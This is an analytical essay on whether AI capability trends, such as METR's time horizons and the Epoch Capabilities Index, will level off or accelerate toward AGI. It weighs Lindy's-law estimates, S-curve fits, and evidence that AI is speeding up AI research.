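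A gap may also appear in one measure but not another. Clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, but transistor density kept rising for years, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Programs that could divide their work kept getting faster, though programs that had to do their steps in order gained much less. The continued gains are a reason to doubt that a limit on one route to AGI would stop all progress.

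### Lindy's law as a default

Alexander offers Lindy's law to people who don't claim to understand what drives the trend. It is the rule that a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, seven years ago, so the default is another seven years. Assuming that such lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, a type of power law, he puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%.

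The figure follows from a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott first published in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose someone comes across a process at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If seven years have passed, the total will be at least N years only when that fraction is 7/N or less, so

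P(total ≥ N) = 7/N

The chance of lasting at least nine years in total is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance of ending within two years is 22%. The chance of reaching 14 years is one half, so the median is seven more years.

This default gives some support to both sides. A sceptic who says that progress will probably flatten within two years needs a specific reason. But if AGI is three years away on the current trend, the same formula gives a 30% chance that the trend ends first. That estimate comes from an essay written against the S-curve argument.

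### How far the 22% depends on its assumptions

Before the observer learns how old the process is, the fraction is equally likely to take any value. That remains true afterwards only if every order of magnitude was equally plausible for the total lifetime, so that a trend of 100 to 1,000 years seemed as likely as one of 1 to 10. That assumption makes no sense for an exponential that consumes resources. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, seven more years would multiply it by about 78,000. If the trend can't last more than another seven years, and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the chance that it ends within two years rises from 22% to 44%.

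"On average" is also ambiguous. Under Gott's formula, the mean remaining life is infinite because a few extremely long-lived processes outweigh all the others, so Alexander's seven years can only be a median. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021), a paper on how long alien civilisations might send out signals, notes that flat power laws have this infinite mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) defines the law by the mean, which requires a steeper distribution. If the mean remaining life is seven years, the chance of ending within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

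The starting date matters even more. Alexander says the relevant period is the time since the trend last changed shape. METR's time horizons have grown markedly faster since 2024 than before, so by his rule the current trend may be only about two years old.

| Assumption | Chance that the trend ends within two years |
|---|---|
| Trend began with the rise of deep learning in 2012 | 13% |
| Trend began in 2019 (Alexander) | 22% |
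| Trend began in 2019, and the mean remaining life is seven years | 40% |
| Trend began in 2019 and can't last more than seven more years | 44% |
| Trend began in 2024 | 50% |

In this calculation, an "end" means any change in the curve's shape. The change in 2024 was an acceleration, and the next one could be too, so only part of each percentage supports the sceptics.

It is also unclear why an old trend should be more likely to continue than a young one, since old dogs aren't more likely to survive than young ones. Gott's formula gives a 14-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 28, close to the record age for a dog. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies that his rule works for a dog chosen at random but not for one chosen because it is old. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, concludes that the rule has a grain of truth but not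 the universal predictive power Gott attributes to it.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) suggests what the grain of truth might be. The effect appears even when nothing becomes sturdier with age, as long as people don't know how fragile each thing is. Suppose half of all trends have a 50% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 10% chance. A new trend then has a 47% chance of ending within two years. After seven years, nearly all the fragile trends have ended, and a survivor has only a 20% chance of ending within the next two. Its age is evidence that it was one of the sturdy ones all along, not that it has become sturdier.

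The Lindy effect, in which a trend's expected remaining life grows with its age, is a decent argument for some confidence in AI progress, which has outlasted many predictions of its end. The argument weakens if the risk of the trend ending grows over time. Ord shows that a Lindy effect can persist even then, but an exponential that needs several times more compute each year quickly runs out of room to grow, and its past survival is little evidence about a limit it has never been near.

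Gott also warns against using the rule at special moments, such as a wedding, where the guests are there to see the marriage begin. People in 2026 may be asking about the end of the AI trend because something unusual is happening, such as training pauses or AI systems taking over more of the research. If so, the present isn't a random moment in the trend.

When he tested the rule on world leaders who were in office in May 1993, 295 of the 312 whose cases he could settle left within the range it gave with 95% confidence. This result is less impressive than it first looks because the range is so wide, from one thirty-ninth of the time already served to 39 times as long. For a seven-year-old trend, that means anywhere from about two months to 273 more years.

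Predictions can be much more precise when they use knowledge of the process. When Bill Clinton had been president of the United States for 127 days, the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more. Gott used the constitution's two-term limit and the records of earlier presidents to narrow this to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton served 2,795 more days.

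## Whether the AI data show a bend

METR's time horizons show no bend up to spring 2026. The leading models then became too good for METR's tasks, so later evidence comes mostly from other measures, which are harder to interpret.

### METR's trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested 12 leading models on 170 tasks that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They estimated each model's 50% horizon, h, and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

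log2(h) = a + t/d

Here t is the model's release date, a is a constant and d is the doubling time. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and the line accounted for at least 96% of the variation.

In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, with more long ones. The doubling time depends on both the tasks and the period:

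| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019–2025 | 207 days |
| Original, without the shortest tasks | 2023–2025 | 172 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2019 | 196 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days |

Some of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. They lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. This added one to two doublings to the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

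On the new tasks, METR's estimates for some leading models are:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

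The values up to Opus 4.5 date from January, and a correction in March lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The uncertainty is much larger than this correction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 had already reached half that.

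METR is more confident about the slope of the trend than about any single model's horizon. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out higher, which shifts the whole line up but hardly changes its slope.

Kwa and colleagues considered an S-curve, but they wrote in an appendix that without any sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They also thought 12 models were too few to support a curve with more parameters.

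### An S-curve that bends in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on their curve the bend had already happened. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and about 18 for the exponential.

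The S-curve has an unfair advantage because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise squared error in minutes, then judged both curves by that same measure. METR fitted its line to logarithms, so a 20% miss counts equally for every model. In minutes, a 20% miss is 30 minutes for a model with a horizon of 150 minutes but one minute for a model with a horizon of five, so the stronger model's squared error is 900 times as large. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the few newest models, and GPT-2's 2 seconds could be wrong by a factor of ten without affecting it.

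They acknowledge that the different fitting methods make comparisons like this unfair. Another of their results shows how much the method matters. Their more flexible exponential model could have reproduced METR's curve exactly, but its squared error was 2,875, eight times METR's, probably because they fitted it to success rates on individual tasks instead of to squared minutes.

### The ceiling that models have passed

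A better test is whether later models stayed below the S-curve's ceiling. Ge and colleagues don't give the ceiling, but their other numbers put an upper limit on it, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point.

GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point, with a horizon of about 138 minutes on the original tasks. If the curve passed exactly through GPT-5, its value at the inflection point was below 138 minutes, and its ceiling was below twice 138 minutes, or 4.6 hours. The curve's average squared error over 15 models was 27, so it missed any one of them by at most 20 minutes. A miss that large on GPT-5 would raise the highest possible ceiling to 5.3 hours.

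Claude Opus 4.5 was already close to this limit. In a 22 January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave it a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks. Ge and colleagues' preprint is dated 9 February, but its 15 models do not include Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours and Mythos Preview at least 16. Both estimates use the newer tasks, which had raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same percentage gives 8.2 hours, which is within the wide interval for Opus 4.6 but about half the 16-hour minimum for Mythos Preview. The curve's bend was therefore too early and its ceiling too low, as is usually the case with early logistic fits.

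Scott Alexander puts the paper first in his list of bends that people called too early. His Astral Codex Ten essay charts the original curve, with a star marking the next model released. The results support him, but he describes the curve as the researchers' prediction. They had said that they were only trying to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

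Alexander's criticism fits the later version better. Ge and colleagues turned the preprint into *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its abstract still describes the inflection point as past. Ge and colleagues do not seem to have replied to Alexander publicly.

Their more modest claim, that data alone can't rule out either an exponential or a plateau, still holds, and it is close to what Kwa and colleagues had said in their appendix. The failure of one S-curve shows that horizons did not level off in 2025, but a curve with a ceiling of 500 hours would fit the same data about as well as an exponential.

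### Multiplying base ability by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that gives a reason for the bend. It treats a language model's horizon as the product of its base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, and the benefit of training it to reason:

h = c × b(t) × (1 + g × r(t))

Here b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, each following its own S-curve over time, and c and g are constants. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains from pretraining were slowing when reasoning training arrived and kept total ability growing. The fitted curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

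To support the idea, they proved a theorem about a simpler model, a plain product of S-curves. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, and an S-curve's growth rate is its starting rate, k, times the fraction of the ceiling it has yet to cover. A product of S-curves therefore grows at the rate

k1 (1 − y1/L1) + k2 (1 − y2/L2) + …

where each y is a component's current level and L its ceiling. Every term starts at its maximum and can only fall. Suppose three components have the same k and together double a model's horizon every four months. When one levels off, the doubling time lengthens to six months. When another does, it lengthens to twelve, and when the last one does, growth stops. A plain product can slow down but never speed up, whereas METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before.

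The fitted model avoids this problem because of the 1 in the brackets. While r is tiny, the bracketed term is close to 1, so reasoning adds almost nothing to growth. Growth speeds up when r becomes large enough to matter, then slows as r nears its ceiling. The model therefore allows one acceleration from reasoning, which fits the data so far. To include a second acceleration, perhaps from AI doing more of the research, the model would need another component.

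Later data can test this model. In it, reasoning was at half its ceiling in June 2026, so the term in brackets can at most double from there. Base ability had passed half its ceiling in 2024, so it can't double again. Horizons should therefore never reach four times the model's value for June 2026. If an AI system reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours), the model would be very hard to defend.

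The prediction also assumes that nobody finds another method as important as reasoning. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and add that only knowledge of the field, not curve fitting, can show whether to expect one. Their argument for a plateau thus depends on the missing-methods premise, which the data can't establish.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In the simpler of their two versions, the chance p that a model completes a task is given by

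log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log2 t)

where α is the model's ability, t is the human time, f converts human time into difficulty for AI, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects success. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it take any smooth shape that never goes down, and it came out nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes but close to straight elsewhere. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three. Both of their versions predicted results on tasks held out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 of the scores they used.

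A small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon on the flat stretch. Suppose each doubling of human time normally adds one unit of difficulty but only 0.2 units between 2 and 30 minutes, and that ability rises by three units a year. A model would cover the 3.9 doublings from 2 to 30 minutes in about three months instead of sixteen, and anyone watching only the horizon would think progress had become five times as fast.

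METR's published values mostly don't show this jump, because a straight line can't fit the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of α and plotted them on METR's chart, the two sets of points almost coincided. METR's points matched Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of models' ability than of the length of tasks they could actually complete in 2023 and 2024.

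The flat stretch can't explain the fast growth since then. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 had a horizon of 29 minutes on the original tasks, so leading models were leaving the stretch by then. Fifteen and a half months later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, which is 4.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. Using the low end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, the doubling time is 4.5 months. The change of tasks probably accounts for some of this speed, but both figures are well below the original seven months. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth itself, and their fits nearly agree with METR's for the strongest models.

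Their result matters more for the future. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond that. If difficulty rises steeply for week-long tasks, the horizon trend will bend even if ability keeps growing at the same pace. If difficulty stays flat, horizons will rise sharply without any breakthrough. To find out whether the trend in ability has bent, researchers will need to check how difficulty changes as the horizon does.

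### Why horizons might steepen

METR's paper also gives an argument for faster growth rather than a bend. An AGI that succeeded at least half the time on every task human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite 50% horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system is ever built, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

Each doubling would then have to take less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of its predecessor, all the infinitely many doublings together take d/(1 − q) months. With a first doubling of four months:

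| Time for each doubling | Time for the next three doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| same as the one before | 12.0 months | never |
| 2% shorter | 11.8 months | 16.7 years |
| 5% shorter | 11.4 months | 6.7 years |
| 10% shorter | 10.8 months | 3.3 years |

Over the next three doublings, these paths differ by little more than a month. METR's horizon estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, which is at least one doubling, or four months of progress. Measuring the steepening from data is therefore hard for the same reason as detecting an early S-curve. In a January METR note, Thomas Kwa reports that changing one parameter for this steepening in a prominent forecasting model can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

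A sceptic can accept the whole argument, because it only describes what must happen if AGI arrives. It gives no evidence that AGI will.

This definition of AGI is also stricter than "the level of a skilled human". People fail more often on longer tasks too, so a system could match them with a long but finite horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of only about an hour and a half for their human testers, using the same method as for models. They think this figure is too low, because their payment scheme encouraged testers to guess or give up early and move on.

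The weak human results can produce absurd numbers. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares Claude Opus 4.5 with METR's human testers and arrives at a horizon of about 845,000 years. Its author warns against taking the figure seriously and concludes only that Claude had roughly caught up with METR's testers, who had not been given much reason to persist. Better-paid experts would do better. To see whether the trend in horizons is about to steepen, METR would need reliable human results on long tasks, which are the most expensive to collect.

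### Other measures of ability

METR also calculates 80% horizons. In its 2025 paper, these were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. METR fits only two numbers for each model and takes both horizons from the resulting curve, so the 80% horizons aren't independent support for the trend. A model that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes shallower.

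The Epoch Capabilities Index is more independent. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, without using human times. Scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) show no bend:

| Model | Date | Index | Points per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
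| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Rates between single models are noisy. Epoch's line through all the leading models gives a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

A steady rise on this index is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons, because the index has no natural unit. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the time horizon doubled about six times, so one doubling corresponds to roughly four points. At 14 to 16 points a year, horizons would double every three to three and a half months. If this conversion held for GPT-6 Astra, its horizon would be about 64 hours, but nobody has tested whether it does. If each doubling started to need more points, horizon growth would slow even while the index kept rising at the same rate.

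METR also used this index to estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, though the released models show no slowdown.

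All of these measures favour tasks that a program can score, and the sceptics expect progress on those to continue. Kwa and colleagues tried to test messier work by rating their longer tasks on 16 features of real jobs, such as a changing environment, scarce resources or an unclear standard of success. Among tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But models improved just as fast on the messier half of the tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

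This is some evidence against a plateau on messy work, but the tasks weren't very messy. They averaged 3.2 of the 16 messiness features, and none had more than 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

### OpenAI's real research tasks

The best evidence for a slowdown comes from OpenAI's records of how well agents do on the company's own research work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam read these records as flat. By November he had newer data, and he now describes slow growth. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that agents completed 80% of the time rose, but far less than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and far less than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI automates its own research by 2027.

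OpenAI's figures show a different result at a lower success rate. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, so the odds of success rose 2.9-fold, from 0.30 to 0.85. In the simplest form of METR's curve, the odds equal the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task, so the horizon also grew 2.9-fold. If a typical task takes three hours, the horizon rose from 54 minutes to 2.6 hours. This growth equals one doubling every 4.6 months, about as fast as METR's recent trend.

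This calculation depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the odds fall by a factor of 2.8 with each doubling of length instead of 2, the doubling time is seven months. The calculation also covers March to October, whereas Naam's comparison starts in June. At METR's pace, the four months he considers contain only about one doubling, so slow progress over that period doesn't show that the trend has bent.

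Naam's claim about the level is better supported. A horizon of 2.6 hours on real research is about a sixth of the 16 hours that Mythos Preview had reached on METR's tasks by spring. A METR study of different fields found similar gaps, with horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A constant gap delays AGI without slowing the growth in horizons. If horizons double every four and a half months, a sixfold gap would put real research about a year behind METR's tasks.

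Naam believes the gap is growing, which would be much worse for forecasts based on METR's trend. OpenAI's data can't settle this yet. Success rates would understate the improvement if staff give agents harder work as they come to trust them, and overstate it if staff learn which tasks suit agents and stop handing over the rest.

### Above 16 hours

METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in spring. If a test has ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, a model that completes five of them has a horizon of 16 hours in the simplest form of METR's curve. With six successes the horizon is 24 hours, with seven it is 37, and with eight it is 64. Two or three lucky successes can therefore more than double the measured horizon. METR's real fit uses all the tasks, which helps, but when a model succeeds at nearly everything shorter, the longest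 tasks determine where its curve crosses 50%.

The human times for the longest tasks are the least certain. METR had no usable human times for 29% of its 228 tasks, including most of the longer ones, and relied on experts' estimates instead. Kwa's note includes a colleague's warning that METR could therefore be misjudging the acceleration of 2025. If the estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, Opus 4.6's horizon would be six hours instead of 12, and the doubling time since October 2024 would be 4.3 months instead of 3.3. METR's human times could also be too low, because when it timed people it counted only successful attempts, which tend to be quicker.

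Forecasters who use METR's data leave out the strongest models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows METR's rule of excluding any model with a horizon above 16 hours, then extends the fitted line to tasks of 2,000 hours. This keeps bad measurements out of the fit, but the fit then can't show whether progress bends above 16 hours.

In METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, some abilities kept growing exponentially. This is the best sign so far that horizons did not level off just after the old tasks ran out, though METR again relied on estimates of how long the new tasks take people. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where people were more accurate, according to Newsroom America. These tasks are too new to show a trend, so nobody can yet tell whether judgement is improving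 exponentially from a low level or has stopped improving.

Even a precise horizon of several months would be hard to interpret. METR's original tasks are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a person's job for three years alone, or only with regular feedback from a manager. He concludes that the question has no right answer, because METR had no tasks that involve interacting with a person.

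## How long it would take to find and use a new method

If AGI needs a method that nobody has yet, someone has to find it, companies have to make it work at the scale of today's largest models, and then they have to train a system with it. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that these three steps together might delay AGI very little.

### Alexander's waiting times

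Alexander lists the landmark discoveries behind today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. He treats them as a family tree and asks where AGI would branch off. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong with language models. On their view, the missing method would be about as big an advance as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

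He then applies Lindy's law to the wait. If the last advance of a given size came T years ago, the chance that the next one comes within x years is

P = x / (T + x)

If T is the age of a method, the chance of an equally big advance reaches 25% within T/3 years. The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years. Deep learning is 16 years old, so there is the same chance of an advance as big as deep learning within about five years.

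| Last advance of the same size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

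Many people expect language models to reach AGI in about three to five years without a new method. Alexander concludes that needing one doesn't justify placing AGI in a vague, distant future. That is a good reply to anyone who is certain that AGI is far away. But his estimates also include what most people would call a substantial delay. His formula gives a 25% chance that a transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, and the medians for his two cases are 2035 and 2042.

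### Which advances to count

The answer depends heavily on which row of the table applies, and Alexander's dates aren't consistent. He dates the transformer by its publication, but human feedback and chain-of-thought reasoning by the products that made them famous. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published their method for learning from human preferences in June 2017, the same month the transformer was published. Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, in January 2022. If the landmarks are dated by invention, the most recent one is almost five years old instead of two.

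Few people in 2017 knew how much the transformer would matter. The next method that matters as much may already have been published without anyone recognizing its importance. If so, the first of the three delays is over.

A different way to estimate the wait gives a similar answer. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that trend-breaking breakthroughs come "more like every 10 years than every couple of years", at least for automating software engineering. He meant this as a reason to doubt that AGI would arrive by early 2027. If such breakthroughs come at random, once a decade on average, the chance of one within x years is 1 − e^(−x/10). That is 26% for three years and 39% for five, so Greenblatt's rate supports Alexander's conclusion slightly more than Alexander's own rate does. The two estimates differ more for long waits.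 The chance of no breakthrough within 27 years is 7% at Greenblatt's rate and 25% by Lindy's law.

Greenblatt also points out that the existing trend already includes some substantial advances. If the missing method is the kind researchers have been finding every few years, finding it would only keep progress at its usual pace, without adding a delay.

### Whether one advance is enough

Both calculations give the chance of *an* advance, which may not be the right one. The transformer was a huge advance and didn't solve continual learning. AGI may also need more than one. Demis Hassabis usually speaks of "one or two more big breakthroughs", according to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. At Greenblatt's rate of one breakthrough a decade, these possibilities change the odds a lot:

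| What AGI needs | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one breakthrough | 26% | 39% | 63% |
| One of the right kind, if half of them are | 14% | 22% | 39% |
| Two breakthroughs | 4% | 9% | 26% |

Hassabis nevertheless expects AGI in "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year". He must think that breakthroughs now come much more often than once a decade, or use the word for smaller advances than Greenblatt does.

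Alexander expects discoveries to come faster than before, so he treats the waits from Lindy's law as an upper bound. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but a growing field puts more people on the problem, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel out. The number of AI researchers, however, has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to help them. Calling the waits an upper bound seems too strong, because their distribution has such a long tail, but his argument is a fair reason to shorten the estimates.

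### From invention to use

Alexander thinks the second delay has mostly disappeared. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, he says, and companies have already scaled up. If someone invents a new method in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

| Method | Published | First product to make it famous | Lag |
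|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | 2 years 7 months |

Scaling up explains only about half of the first lag. In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than its first GPT model. It took another two and a half years to release ChatGPT, and spent much of that time learning to make a model follow instructions and turning the result into a product.

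The lag for chain-of-thought reasoning is a better guide to the future, because companies already had large models and plenty of chips in January 2022. They still took more than two and a half years to go from prompting models to reason this way to reliably training them to do it. Compute can't have been the main obstacle, since companies were spending so little on reward training when it first worked well. They had to find a recipe that worked and build tasks and checkers for it. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1, so copying the recipe took far less time than finding it.

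Two and a half years is much longer than the "few months of confusion" that Alexander expects if scaling stops working. He imagines companies trying methods they already have until one produces a breakthrough. But he also says companies won't risk pursuing such methods while scaling still works, so nobody would have tested them on large models beforehand.

A new method also might not be able to use existing chips well. The transformer replaced recurrent networks partly because it can process all the tokens in a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. A method that has to learn from each experience before having the next would leave most of a large data centre idle, unless many copies could pool what they learned.

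The length of the third delay depends on where in training the new method is used. Reward training could start from a finished pretrained model. A replacement for pretraining would need smaller test runs, then a new run of several months. If the method also had to learn from slow real-world tasks, waiting for feedback would add to the delay, though the wait would be shorter if the method could learn from far fewer attempts.

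### The AI winters

Interest in AI and funding for it have collapsed twice, in periods researchers call "AI winters". The first came in the mid-1970s, after the American military's research agency cut its funding and a report by the mathematician James Lighthill persuaded the British government to do the same. The second began in the late 1980s, when companies lost faith in expert systems, programs that followed rules written by human specialists.

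These winters fall in the longest gap on Alexander's list, the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. Someone applying Lindy's law in 1984, when the multi-layer perceptron was 17 years old, would have put the chance of waiting until at least 2010 at 17/43, or about 40%. So the winters don't refute Alexander's method, but they show how long an unlucky wait can be.

Much of that gap was a delay in using methods that had already been found. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the procedure companies still use to train networks with several layers. But it took until 2012 for a network trained this way, AlexNet, to win a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. AlexNet needed 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics chips made for video games, and researchers in 1986 had nothing comparable.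 This supports Alexander's point about compute, since researchers who published a good idea today wouldn't have to wait 26 years for chips.

If Tom Reed is right that the missing ingredient is a record of how people do unrecorded jobs, existing data centres don't contain it, and a promising new method could sit unused until companies collect one.

A loss of funding also looks less likely than in the 1970s, when research depended heavily on government grants. AI companies now earn a lot from their products, and customers would keep paying for useful models even if the next ones were no better. Investors might stop paying for ever larger data centres, but companies would still have their existing chips and, with no larger model to train, more reason to try unfamiliar methods on them.

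### How much AI already speeds up research

AI's help with research is the main reason to expect a shorter delay than history suggests. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions OpenAI's next target, which is to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning.

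In the same month, Anthropic made the more specific claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both companies were assessing their own work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Leading a quarter of the work needn't make the whole company much faster, and Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. That finding soon looked out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors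 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting that threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause.

Estimates of the speed-up rose quickly that autumn. Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and later at 1.7, and METR's central estimate in November was 1.9. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's figures range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

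In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that even doubling the rate of AI progress implies an enormous effect on the researchers. Progress comes from compute and better algorithms, and their growth rates add. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of growth a year. If compute keeps contributing one, doubling the total from two units to four takes three units from algorithms, so algorithmic research has to go three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

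Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and this compute matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed rises further after some months, and she settles on about ten times as much. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which METR considers very weak evidence.

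The tenfold figure follows from Cotra's assumptions, and nobody has measured it. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the speed of discovery would take 4.8 times as much labour rather than nine times as much.

### Engineering or invention

If AI mainly helps a company improve its existing methods, the company can double its pace without getting closer to a new one. In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic separates engineering (writing code, setting up the machines and overseeing training) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). Finding a new method depends mostly on research.

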